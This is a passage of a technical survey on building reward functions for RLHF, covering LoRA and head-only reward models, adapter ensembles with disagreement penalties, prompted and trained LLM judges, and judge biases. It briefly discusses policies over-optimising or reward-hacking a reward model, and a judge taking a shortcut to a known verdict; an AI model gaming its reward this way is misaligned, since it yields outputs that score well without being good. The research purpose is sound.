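With one synthetic dataset, LoRA scored 12 points higher than head-only training on chat and 10 points lower on reasoning. LoRA was also better on chat and worse on reasoning with each of the six other synthetic datasets of equal size that the researchers tested both ways. Its average score was higher with five of the seven datasets, and 0.6 points higher over all seven.

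One explanation is that 300 pairs are enough to adapt the backbone's features to common kinds of conversation, but too few to preserve its ability in mathematics and code. Training only a head leaves those features unchanged. With so little data, the choice between an adapter and a head depends mostly on which kinds of questions the reward function will be used for.

LoRA may help more with larger datasets. On a full human-labelled dataset, the summary table in *Less is Enough* lists 71.2 for LoRA and 64.7 for the head alone. But the detailed LoRA table repeats the head-only figures for that dataset, so one of the two tables must be wrong.

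Full training can also do worse than an adapter when data is scarce. In a separate test, Li, Wu and colleagues used about 200 toxic examples to train a classifier to detect toxic requests. LoRA did best, and training all the weights did clearly worse, which they attributed to overfitting.

### When an adapter might be too small

An adapter with few weights can store only a limited amount of information. Thinking Machines tested this by training Llama and Qwen models to write answers, using adapters of ranks 1 to 512 and full training. High-rank adapters learned as quickly as full training. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first and then learned more slowly, with the slowdown coming sooner at lower ranks. In a later test by Baseten, a company that hosts models, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full training at 30,000 examples, while higher ranks kept up.

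These models were trained to write, so they could learn from every word of an example answer. A preference label carries much less information, at most one bit, because it records only which of two answers won.

Thinking Machines use a similar count to explain a result from reinforcement learning. They trained a policy on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt provides one bit, the training provided 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, and training it worked as well as training the full model.

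The same arithmetic suggests that reward models rarely need large adapters. The 26 million pairs that Liu and colleagues kept for Skywork-Reward-V2 carry at most 26 million bits, fewer than the 44 million weights of a rank-16 adapter on an 8B backbone. Even a rank-1 adapter has hundreds of times more weights than there are bits in the 6,800 pairs that Wang and colleagues used. This is an extrapolation, since Thinking Machines trained no reward models.

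Capacity also does not seem to be the only limit. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full training for 400-million-parameter models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The 29,095 training labels carried at most one bit each, and even a tiny adapter has more weights than the labels have bits, but full training still led by 2.1 to 2.8 points. When one of the models also learned to write a reason after its verdict, LoRA matched full training, although there was far more to learn. A shortage of capacity would instead have hurt LoRA more when the model had to write reasons.

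The backbone's earlier training may matter more. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, started from a 7B Llama model trained to follow instructions but not to predict rewards. They report, without giving figures, that LoRA alone performed poorly on this model, so they first trained all the weights on one preference dataset and then added adapters.

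Poor settings can also make LoRA look worse than it is. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full training, so using the same rate for both puts one of them at a disadvantage. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than they hurt full training. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with the same number of weights. Sidahmed and colleagues put adapters only on the attention matrices, so better placement might have closed some of the gap they found.

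Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. Reward models trained by the two methods could therefore be equally accurate on a test set but give different scores to the unusual answers that a policy produces during training.

### Results about the policy

Many results about "LoRA in RLHF", including the rank-1 result from Thinking Machines, concern the policy. The Thinking Machines experiment had no reward model because the reward came from checking whether the mathematical answer was correct.

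Training the policy through an adapter can even hide differences between reward functions. *Judging the Judges* compares policies trained on three rewards, two from single judges and one from a combination of judges. The table gives the policies' average scores on 1,000 test questions.

| Source of the reward | Policy with all weights trained | Policy with LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.296 | 0.295 |
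| Second judge | 0.317 | 0.295 |
| Combination | 0.330 | 0.295 |

The combination was the best reward when the policy was fully trained, but all three rewards looked equally good when it was trained with LoRA. The paper suggests that the adapter's capacity was the limit, which is hard to reconcile with Thinking Machines' success with rank-1 adapters. Whatever the cause, a developer who compared these rewards using only LoRA policies would have seen no reason to prefer the combination.

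### Ensembles of adapters

Since adapters are small, a developer can afford to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Disagreement often means that an answer is unlike anything in the training data, which is where a policy is most likely to find a score that is too high. The developer can then lower the reward for such answers:

$$r_{\text{ens}}(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

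Here $\bar r$ is the average of the members' scores for the answer, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five members score one answer 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and a second answer 0.5, 1.0, 3.5, 3.5 and 4.0. The second answer has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but its standard deviation is 1.45, against 0.06 for the first. With $\lambda$ at 1, the first answer gets 1.94 and the second 1.05, so the policy learns to prefer the answer the members agree on.

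Five separate 8B reward models have 40 billion weights. One 8B backbone with five rank-16 adapters has about 8.2 billion.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ensembles of five LoRA reward models in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. With Llama 2 7B on conversations about helpfulness, a single full reward model was right 68.5% of the time and the LoRA ensemble 71.0%. With a much smaller backbone, the two were nearly equal, at 69.4% and 69.7%. The researchers did not report results for a single LoRA model or an ensemble of full ones, so the gain may come mostly from averaging five models rather than from LoRA.

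The members of the plain ensemble shared a backbone and differed only in their small adapters. They were too alike, and their disagreement did not reliably separate good answers from those of an over-optimised policy. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that pushes the members' $A$ matrices apart. This raised accuracy on Llama 2 to 72.0% and made disagreement grow more steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point.

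The researchers then trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model had labelled the training data and also served as the true standard. A policy trained on the ensemble's average score alone still over-optimised, and its summaries got worse by the true standard. Subtracting the penalty from the average stopped this. They note that the penalty may also discourage good but unusual answers.

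Zhang and colleagues found less benefit from the penalty. In their three-member ensembles, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation worked about as well as taking the plain average. They trained the members without an extra term to keep them different, which may be why the members' disagreement was of little use. Averaging did help, and policies trained with ensembles beat those trained with a single reward model. After PPO training with the LoRA ensemble, the policy scored 4.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. With an ensemble of separate heads on one shared model, it scored 4.20. The difference is small, since each score has an uncertainty of about 0.1.

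Each reward model in an ensemble can add its own arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt. This isn't a problem for a single Bradley–Terry model inside the training loop, but it distorts measurements of disagreement between ensemble members. Two members could rank every answer identically and still differ by 50 points on each one, which would look like extreme uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, adds a term to the loss that keeps each member's scores centred near zero.

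The study compares LoRA ensembles with three other designs, some of which need fewer computing resources. The first trains several small heads on a frozen backbone. The second has a single linear head and calculates how uncertain its weights are. The third switches off random parts of the hidden state and measures how much the score varies. The researchers trained all four on three preference datasets and tested them on the first RewardBench. Their ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

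The single linear head performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. LoRA ensembles and the random switching did better than the two frozen-backbone designs when all started from ordinary Qwen3 models. The frozen designs improved greatly when they started from the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose hidden states already contain the information needed to predict rewards. The researchers tested LoRA ensembles only on backbones of up to 4 billion parameters. They also trained no policies, so a high ranking does not show that a method prevents reward hacking. But a developer who already has a good full reward model can probably get a useful estimate of its uncertainty by training new heads alone, and has less to gain from a set of adapters.

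## Prompted judges with no trained weights

A prompted judge needs no preference data or training run. Its results depend heavily on the choice of model and on how the developer converts the model's text into a number.

### From a prompt to a reward

A short judge prompt might read:

> Rate how well the answer below serves the person who asked the question.
>
> - A false or unsafe claim matters more than anything else.
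> - The answer should deal with what the person actually asked.
> - Extra length earns nothing unless the person can use what it adds.
>
> Write two or three sentences of assessment. Then, on a new line, write a whole number from 1 (useless) to 10 (could hardly be better).
>
> Question: {question}
>
> Answer: {answer}

Suppose someone asks whether to throw out a sourdough starter that smells of nail polish remover. The policy answers that the starter only needs feeding, and that two feedings a day will clear the smell within a few days. Software puts the question and the answer into the judge's prompt. The judge writes that the diagnosis is right and the advice practical, but that the answer should have mentioned mould and pink streaks, which do mean throwing the starter out. The judge ends with a score of 7. The software reads the last whole number in the text and uses it as the reward.

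If the policy writes four answers and the judge scores them 7, 7, 6 and 4, the average is 6. The two answers that scored 7 are each a point above average, so GRPO makes them more likely. Both get the same reward, even if the judge would have preferred one in a direct comparison.

### Ways of getting a number

Ties are common when the reward is just the score the judge writes. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate four answers to each question from 1 to 10, and about a fifth of the questions ended in a tie.

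A language model computes a probability for every score before it writes one, and those probabilities contain more information than the score itself. The developer can use the weighted average as the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k\mid x,y)$$

Here $p(k\mid x,y)$ is the probability the judge assigns to score $k$. If the judge assigns probability 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to a score of 8, the reward is 7.4. If it assigns 0.7 to 7 and 0.3 to 6 for the other answer, that answer's reward is 6.7, so the two answers no longer tie.

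*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this average with the single most likely verdict across four models, several prompt formats and two benchmarks. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the models scored answers one at a time without giving explanations, it raised accuracy on the first RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the averages favoured the right answer in 72% of those ties.

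The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It also works poorly when the judge writes an explanation before scoring. Once the judge has written that an answer is good but misses a warning, for example, almost all the probability goes to one score. In the same study, a brief explanation cut the spread of GPT-4o's scores by more than half and lowered Llama's accuracy with the weighted average from 79.3% to 72.7%.

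Reasoning can still make a judge better. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen3 models choose the better of two answers, with their built-in reasoning mode on or off, in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 10 points. These models had been trained to reason at length, while Wang, Zhang and Choi asked older models for a short explanation. The task also differed, and a choice between two answers loses less than a ten-point score does when the probabilities collapse onto one option.

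Averaging several samples lets a developer keep the judge's reasoning and still get a fine-grained score. The judge assesses the same answer several times with some randomness in its wording, so its scores can differ. Eight samples of 7, 8, 7, 7, 8, 7, 8 and 7 average 7.375, close to the 7.4 in the example. A single score drawn from the example's probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.49, compared with 0.17 for the mean of eight. With eight samples, Lail and Markham's tie rate fell from 20.4% to 4.5%.

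The developer can also have the judge compare answers instead of scoring them. In *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the reward is the number of comparisons an answer wins. One version compares the policy's answers to a prompt with one another, so the best of eight answers can win seven comparisons. The judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers handle this by repeating each comparison and looking for the ranking that contradicts the fewest results.

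The other version compares every answer with a fixed set of anchor answers from a frozen reference model. The table shows what each method returns and how many judgments it needs for a group of eight answers. Judging every pair in both orders would double the last two counts.

| Method | Reward for one answer | Judgments for eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written score | 7 | 8 |
| Probability-weighted score | 7.4 | 8 |
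| Mean of eight samples | 7.375 | 64 |
| Wins within the group | 0 to 7 | 28 |
| Wins against four anchors | 0 to 4 | 32 |

Comparing each answer with a set of anchors takes fewer judgments than comparing all pairs of answers only if there are fewer than about half as many anchors as answers. Wins against anchors also increase as the policy improves, whereas the average number of wins within a group stays the same regardless of quality. But once all the policy's answers beat every anchor, they get the same score and GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

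Counting wins also ignores how much better one answer is than another. Eight nearly identical answers can still receive rewards from 0 to 7, and the optimiser treats those gaps as real differences in quality.

The RRC team trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy with each kind of reward and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. The policy scored 33.2 with a scalar-head reward model, 35.8 with a generative model's probability of preferring the answer, 38.7 with wins within the group and 39.4 with wins against anchors. With eight votes per comparison, the anchor method reached 41.3. The generative judges had been trained on 40,500 labelled comparisons, so the experiment is evidence about how to convert verdicts into rewards, not about how good untrained judges are.

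### Where the human feedback enters

A prompted judge is not trained on preference labels collected for the project, but people's judgments still influence it in several ways. Whoever writes the prompt may decide, for example, that an unsafe claim matters more than a missing detail. Developers often try several prompts on examples that people have labelled and keep the one whose verdicts best match the labels. The judge model has usually been through RLHF, so the preferences of the people who labelled its training data affect its verdicts where the prompt is vague.

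In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a language model used written principles to label pairs of answers, and the labeled pairs then trained an ordinary reward model. Google researchers later tested direct RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), which drops that reward model and has an off-the-shelf language model score the policy's answers during training.

### One-sentence criteria and repeated scoring

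Lail and Markham tested how far simple changes can improve a judge on RewardBench 2. They started from the benchmark's rating prompt, which requires a short explanation before the score, and added one sentence for each domain. For mathematics, they instructed the judge to focus on whether the reasoning is valid and the final answer accurate. They finalized these sentences before collecting any results and kept the models' built-in reasoning switched off.

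| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7 | 72.3 | – | – |
| One score, with criterion | 74.7 | 74.1 | – | – |
| Mean of eight scores | 81.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| Mean of eight, with criterion | 83.6 | 83.4 | 81.5 | 85.8 |

Eight samples raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 points, and three samples gave about 70% of that gain. Smaller models gained more, with 14.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for the even smaller nano. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is smaller and cheaper than Sonnet, had the best result.

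Part of the gain from sampling comes from how Lail and Markham counted ties. They marked a question as wrong whenever the right answer shared the top score, whereas Malik and colleagues award half points. If every tie had been between the right answer and one wrong one, half points would have raised the single-score result to about 82% and the eight-sample result to about 84%, a gain of only about 2 percentage points. The real gain is probably between that and the reported one, since some ties were surely between wrong answers. But breaking ties is useful in itself when the scores are rewards.

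The criteria had less consistent effects. With single scores, GPT-5.4 gained 12.0 points on Math and 3.3 on Safety, while its changes on the other domains were within the margin of error. With the same Math criterion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.3% to 68.1% with one score and from 89.0% to 75.3% with eight. A criterion that helps one judge can apparently hurt another, so a developer has to test the wording on the model that will use it.

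Lail and Markham also tried showing the judge an example answer with its score. This added a point or two to single scores and almost nothing to the mean of eight scores.

### Rubrics for each question, and guides for a whole domain

A model can also write a new rubric for every question before judging the answers, instead of using one sentence per domain. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this often made judges worse. The paper introduces Eval-Skill, a system that writes one longer guide for each domain and reuses it. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench 2.

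| Judge | No guidance | Its own rubric for each question | Reusable guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.0 | 50.6 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 68.7 | 86.8 |

Most of Qwen3 8B's loss was on Safety, where its accuracy fell from 69.6% to 41.1%. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics, Qwen was back at 57.0%, no better than without a rubric.

To find out why, the researchers sorted 200 of Qwen's failures from each domain. In 34% of them the rubric had left out the point that mattered, and in 24% its criteria were too rigid or did not fit the answers. The model writes the rubric from the question alone, so it has to predict how the answers will differ. If all four answers about a sourdough starter recommend feeding it, a criterion about feeding does not help to rank them, and the difference that matters may be their advice on mould. These results cover only rubrics written this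 way, and expert-written ones may work better.

An Eval-Skill guide contains a procedure for judging and a list of principles. The system builds it from 100 labelled cases per domain:

1. The judge tries the cases, and a stronger model studies its verdicts alongside the right answers.
2. The stronger model drafts five different procedures. The system tests each on the same 100 cases, keeps the best two and adds a merger of them.
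3. The stronger model adds principles based on further verdicts, and the system picks the guide that scores highest on the 100 cases.

The tests used the remaining cases. The guide helped Qwen3 8B in all five domains, most on Safety, where accuracy rose to 93.3%. For DeepSeek, a simpler guide made without the search reached 84.9%, so the search added about 2 points. Turning on Qwen's reasoning mode without the guide raised its average to 67.6%, most of the way to the 70.5% it reached with the guide.

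The guides seem to capture what counts as a good answer in a particular domain. A guide built for Focus lowered accuracy on Factuality by 21 points. For JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs with objectively correct answers, the researchers mixed the domains and made a single guide. It helped stronger models but not the small Qwen models, which had trouble following its many conditions.

Both studies gave their judges information that an ordinary reward function would not have. Lail and Markham's software used each question's known domain to choose the criterion. Yue and colleagues also chose the guide by domain, and wrote it using labelled cases from the benchmark itself. To do the same in RLHF, a developer would have to sort the training prompts into domains and obtain labelled cases that resemble those prompts.

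The figures also can't be compared with leaderboard scores that include the Ties domain, which both studies left out. Lail and Markham gave equal weight to every question instead of every domain. If their five domains had equal weight, GPT-5.4's score would fall from 83.6% to 78.6%, because it got only 48.8% on precise instruction following, one of the smallest domains. Haiku's would fall from 85.8% to 84.0%. Yue and colleagues already average by domain, but their judges choose the best of four answers shown together, so they can't give two answers the same top score.

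### A better prompt or a better model

Morandi (2026), in *RTLC*, tried to maximise the accuracy of one judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. A plain prompt gave 64.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Telling the model to explain the topic to a beginner and look for gaps in its explanation raised this to 74.0%. A majority vote over ten such attempts reached 77.7%, and having the model criticise all ten and then decide reached 78.6%.

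Newer models do better with no such help. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and reports JudgeBench scores of 81.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, the successor to Morandi's model, 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparing these with GPT-4o's 66.7% suggests that judges have improved a lot, although JudgeBench dates from 2024 and some newer models may have seen its questions in training.

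A model can also be too small to judge well. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests on the first RewardBench, Qwen3 0.6B was right less than half the time on hard chat and safety questions, even with reasoning.

In the same study, instructions helped more than reasoning on one kind of question, safety. A detailed rubric raised Qwen3 4B's safety score from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning raised it to only 87.7%. Whether a refusal is right depends on a policy that somebody has chosen, which a model cannot work out through more reasoning.

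### Position bias

A judge that compares two answers may favour the one it reads first or the one it reads second. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far its choices departed from an even split between the two positions. On MT-Bench, which has human verdicts on chat answers, the figure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B, which therefore picked one position about 69% of the time.

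Reasoning models tended to be less biased, but GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a bias of 0.094, although the researchers had predicted less than 0.05 for both. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models almost immune to position bias, but its tests used multiple-choice questions and collections of documents, not comparisons between answers.

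The same judge can also be nearly neutral on one task and heavily biased on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which includes comparisons of summaries, it gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs and chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them. GPT-4o-mini had a bias of 0.047 on MT-Bench, but in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) it contradicted itself on 78.7% of the pairs in one set of long answers. The two measures also differ. If a judge favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, the errors cancel in Norman and colleagues' bias figure but still count as contradictions.

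Repeating the question with the answers in the same order does not correct position bias, because averaging the verdicts reduces only random noise. Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most biased judges in the 21-judge test, and both gave almost the same verdicts every time.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and treat a contradiction as a tie. This discards little useful information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compares four judges on JudgeBench and finds that verdicts which change with the order are right 47% to 51% of the time, no better than chance, while stable verdicts are right 60% to 69% of the time. Scoring each answer alone avoids position bias.

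*Judging the Judges* combines the swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human raters on MT-Bench by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. The human verdicts include ties, so some of the improvement may come from the judge declaring more ties.

### Length and style

Length bias matters more than position bias for a reward function, because a policy controls how much it writes but not where its answer appears in the judge's prompt. Recent measurements of length bias disagree. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict, with a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* tests pairs in which one answer is a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long on average. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. The figures below are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred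 the target answer minus the share in which it preferred the other.

| Judge | Padded over short | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred padding on the padded pairs, but had a correlation of only 0.0025 in the larger test. Natural pairs differ in many ways besides length, and those differences can hide a preference that appears when only length changes. The padded pairs are the better guide for RLHF because a policy might learn to pad its responses.

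Formatting affected most of the judges even more than length did. Two human annotators who saw some of the same pairs preferred the markdown version only 57% of the time, so readability alone can't explain the judges' preference.

Developers can strip the formatting before judging, tell the judge to ignore length, or adjust the scores statistically for length. Having the judge reason also helps. When Jayarao and colleagues had a model pad the wrong answers, Qwen3 4B's verdicts stayed the same 83.5% of the time with reasoning and 73.9% without.

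### Self-preference

Judges may also favour their own writing. This is hard to measure, because a strong model may rank its own answers highly simply because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even without knowing who wrote it. The Qwen model's answers ranked first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the others did.

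Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when they hid the source and had models judge selections, which reveal little about writing style. When they added labels, judges gave higher scores to anything labelled as their own and lower scores to anything labelled as another's, regardless of who had produced it. The two results suggest that judges respond to both labels and familiar style, and that hiding names removes only the effect of labels.

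Some apparent self-preference may also be error. A model that gets a question wrong will often miss the mistake in its own answer, and might miss it just as easily in a similar answer from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as bias only how much more the judge favors its own wrong answer than an equally wrong one from a comparable model.

In RLHF, self-preference partly cancels out because all the competing answers come from the same policy. The judge can still favour the answers closest to its own style, and the bias can distort comparisons with anchors from a different model. Common remedies are to hide the source, use a judge from another model family, or combine several judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges also favoured other models from their own family, so a panel needs judges from more than one family.

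### Changing a judge's activations

Labelled examples can change a judge's behaviour without changing its weights or adding to its prompt. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) presents a method that works on a model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. It has three steps:

1. Run up to 130 labelled examples through the model and record each head's average output at the last token.
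2. Search for the set of heads whose averages best capture the preference.
3. When judging a new answer, replace those heads' outputs with the stored averages, ask whether the answer meets the criteria, and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

On the first RewardBench, Qwen2.5-VL 7B had an accuracy of 72.0% as an ordinary prompted judge and 74.6% with eight examples in its prompt. Changing its activations raised accuracy to 77.2%, or 76.1% with only 12 examples. Without the stored averages, judging by the probability of "Yes" was no more accurate than guessing.

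The method was most useful against a known bias. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini lengthen wrong answers without correcting the errors. With ordinary prompting, the Qwen model chose the correct answer over the lengthened wrong one in only 1.4% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 3.9%. Changing Qwen's activations using 80 examples of the problem raised its figure to 78.4%. GPT-4o had shown no preference for length in *Judging the Judges*, so a judge that passes one test of length bias can still fail badly on another.

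A rank-16 LoRA adapter trained on the same number of examples (130) reached 73.6% on RewardBench, 3.6 points lower than changing the activations. This is weak evidence about adapters in general, because the training set was very small and the researchers report only one LoRA configuration.

This method stores the labelled preferences as numbers inside the judge, in places chosen by an optimiser, so it is more than a prompt even though the weights stay fixed. It requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. The developer also cannot read the stored averages as they could read a rubric.

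## Small trained judges guided by a rubric, and the case for them

A small model can apply an instruction badly even when it is as simple as putting accuracy above style. Developers can keep the instruction and also train the judge to follow it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, note that developers often prefer training a judge to prompting the strongest available models, because trained judges perform better at smaller sizes and are less prone to common biases.

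### How a model learns to judge

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained judges of 7 to 32 billion parameters that write out their reasoning and then choose the better of two answers. The prompt instructs the judge to classify the question first. If the question needs mathematics, code or specialist knowledge, the judge solves it and checks both answers against its own solution. For ordinary conversation, it writes a weighted rubric for that question and compares the answers on each criterion.

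The training has two stages:

1. Stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, receive about 8,700 labelled pairs and write reasoning that leads to the labelled choice. The judge learns to reproduce this text.
2. The judge writes its own assessments of labelled pairs. It gets a reward of +1 if its final choice matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

The second stage uses the RLHF objective with the judge in the policy's place:

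$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_a,y_b,l)\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{j\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_a,y_b)}\big[R(j,l)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta\,\big\|\,q_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $q_\theta$ is the judge, $j$ is the text it writes about answers $y_a$ and $y_b$, and $l$ is the label. $R(j,l)$ is the reward, either +1 or −1, and $q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the judge from before this stage.

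Suppose the judge assesses one pair eight times and picks the right answer six times. The average reward is 0.5, so each correct assessment is 0.5 above average and each wrong one is 1.5 below. GRPO then makes the whole text of the six correct assessments more likely, including their reasons. This judge still needs preference data, with the same kind of labels used to train a Bradley–Terry model.

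Training rewards only the verdict, so a judge is also rewarded when it makes the right choice for a bad reason. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without the first stage favoured a tidy list of eleven symptoms. The full RM-R1 judge gave accuracy 40% of the weight and correctly chose the other answer, partly because the list included vision loss, which it called atypical. That reason was doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss.

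Chen and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to a 32B Qwen 2.5 model and tested each version on the first RewardBench.

| Version of the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on the verdict | 89.5 |
| Also told to write a rubric or a solution | 90.1 |
| Also told to sort the question first | 90.8 |
| Also trained on the stronger models' judgments | 91.4 |

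Reinforcement learning on labelled pairs supplied 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, and the two extra instructions supplied 1.3.

The same model, trained on the same data to name the winner without any reasoning, scored 90.9 on RewardBench, only half a point below the full method. The gap was larger on two other benchmarks, RM-Bench (75.4 against 79.1) and RMB (65.9 against 73.0). A judge's RewardBench score is therefore weak evidence about whether its reasoning helps.

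Other teams have varied the training method. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) turn ordinary prompts into judging tasks with a known correct verdict, even when the prompt has no checkable answer. Their judges learned to outline criteria, write a reference answer and recheck the answers for errors. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* uses DPO for the second stage and reports needing only 2% to 40% of the usual amount of training data.

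### Written judgments and scalar heads on the same backbone

A test of whether writing a judgment works better than producing a number has to hold the backbone and the data fixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* with DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built on the 27B Gemma 2 model. The judge writes principles for the question, critiques each answer against them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10.

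The first stage trained the model on its own judgments, after the researchers removed the wrong ones and any questions it always judged correctly. For some judgments, they told the model the best answer in advance, but it then sometimes took a shortcut to the known verdict, especially on reasoning questions. In the second stage, the model received a reward of +1 when it scored the best answer above all the others, and −1 otherwise.

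The table compares it with a Bradley–Terry model that the team trained from the same backbone on all the suitable data. PPE is a benchmark with one part based on human preferences and another on checkable answers.

| Reward function | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, checkable | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with scalar head | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
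| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With one judgment each, the written judge led by 1.3 points on average, but the scalar head scored higher on both parts of PPE. The scalar head's lead was larger on the checkable answers, where written reasoning might be expected to help most. The best result also depended on a scalar head, in a second reward model that the team trained to rate the 32 judgments and keep the better half.

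Written reasoning seems to help more on newer backbones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained one Qwen3 8B model to judge either by naming the winner at once or by reasoning first. It averaged 77.6 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench without reasoning and 84.2 with it. Skywork-Reward-V2, which uses a scalar head on the same backbone, averaged 83.2.

Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples, while the Skywork team used 26 million pairs. This difference is probably the best evidence that a small judge can make up for scarce preference data by reasoning, although Qwen3 had already learned to reason before either team started.

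### A trained rubric writer and a judge that runs code

RM-R1 writes its rubric after seeing both answers, so it may judge two pairs of answers to the same question by different standards. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses two 4-billion-parameter models instead. The first writes a rubric from the question alone, and the second marks a single answer against that rubric. The second model can also run short Python programs to check things like word counts.

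The rubric contains hard rules, which an answer either meets or breaks, and principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. A fixed formula combines them:

$$S=h+\frac{m}{101}$$

Here $h$ is the number of hard rules the answer meets, and $m$ is its average score on the principles. The second term is always below 1, so a high score on the principles can't make up for a broken rule. An answer that meets two of three rules and scores 80 and 60 on two principles gets 2.69. One that meets all three but scores only 20 and 30 gets 3.25.

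One test prompt asked for a college recommendation in which the letter p appeared at least 15 times. The judge ran a program, counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, and chose correctly in all six attempts. An 8B judge that could only read the answers chose the wrong one every time, even though its rubric contained the same rule. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also has a judge run code, and trains its reasoning and tool use together.

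Liu and Wang used preference labels only to filter the training data. A stronger model wrote a rubric from each question and scored the two answers separately, without being shown which one people had preferred. The researchers kept the 73% of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, about 30,000 pairs, and trained both small models on them to imitate the stronger model.

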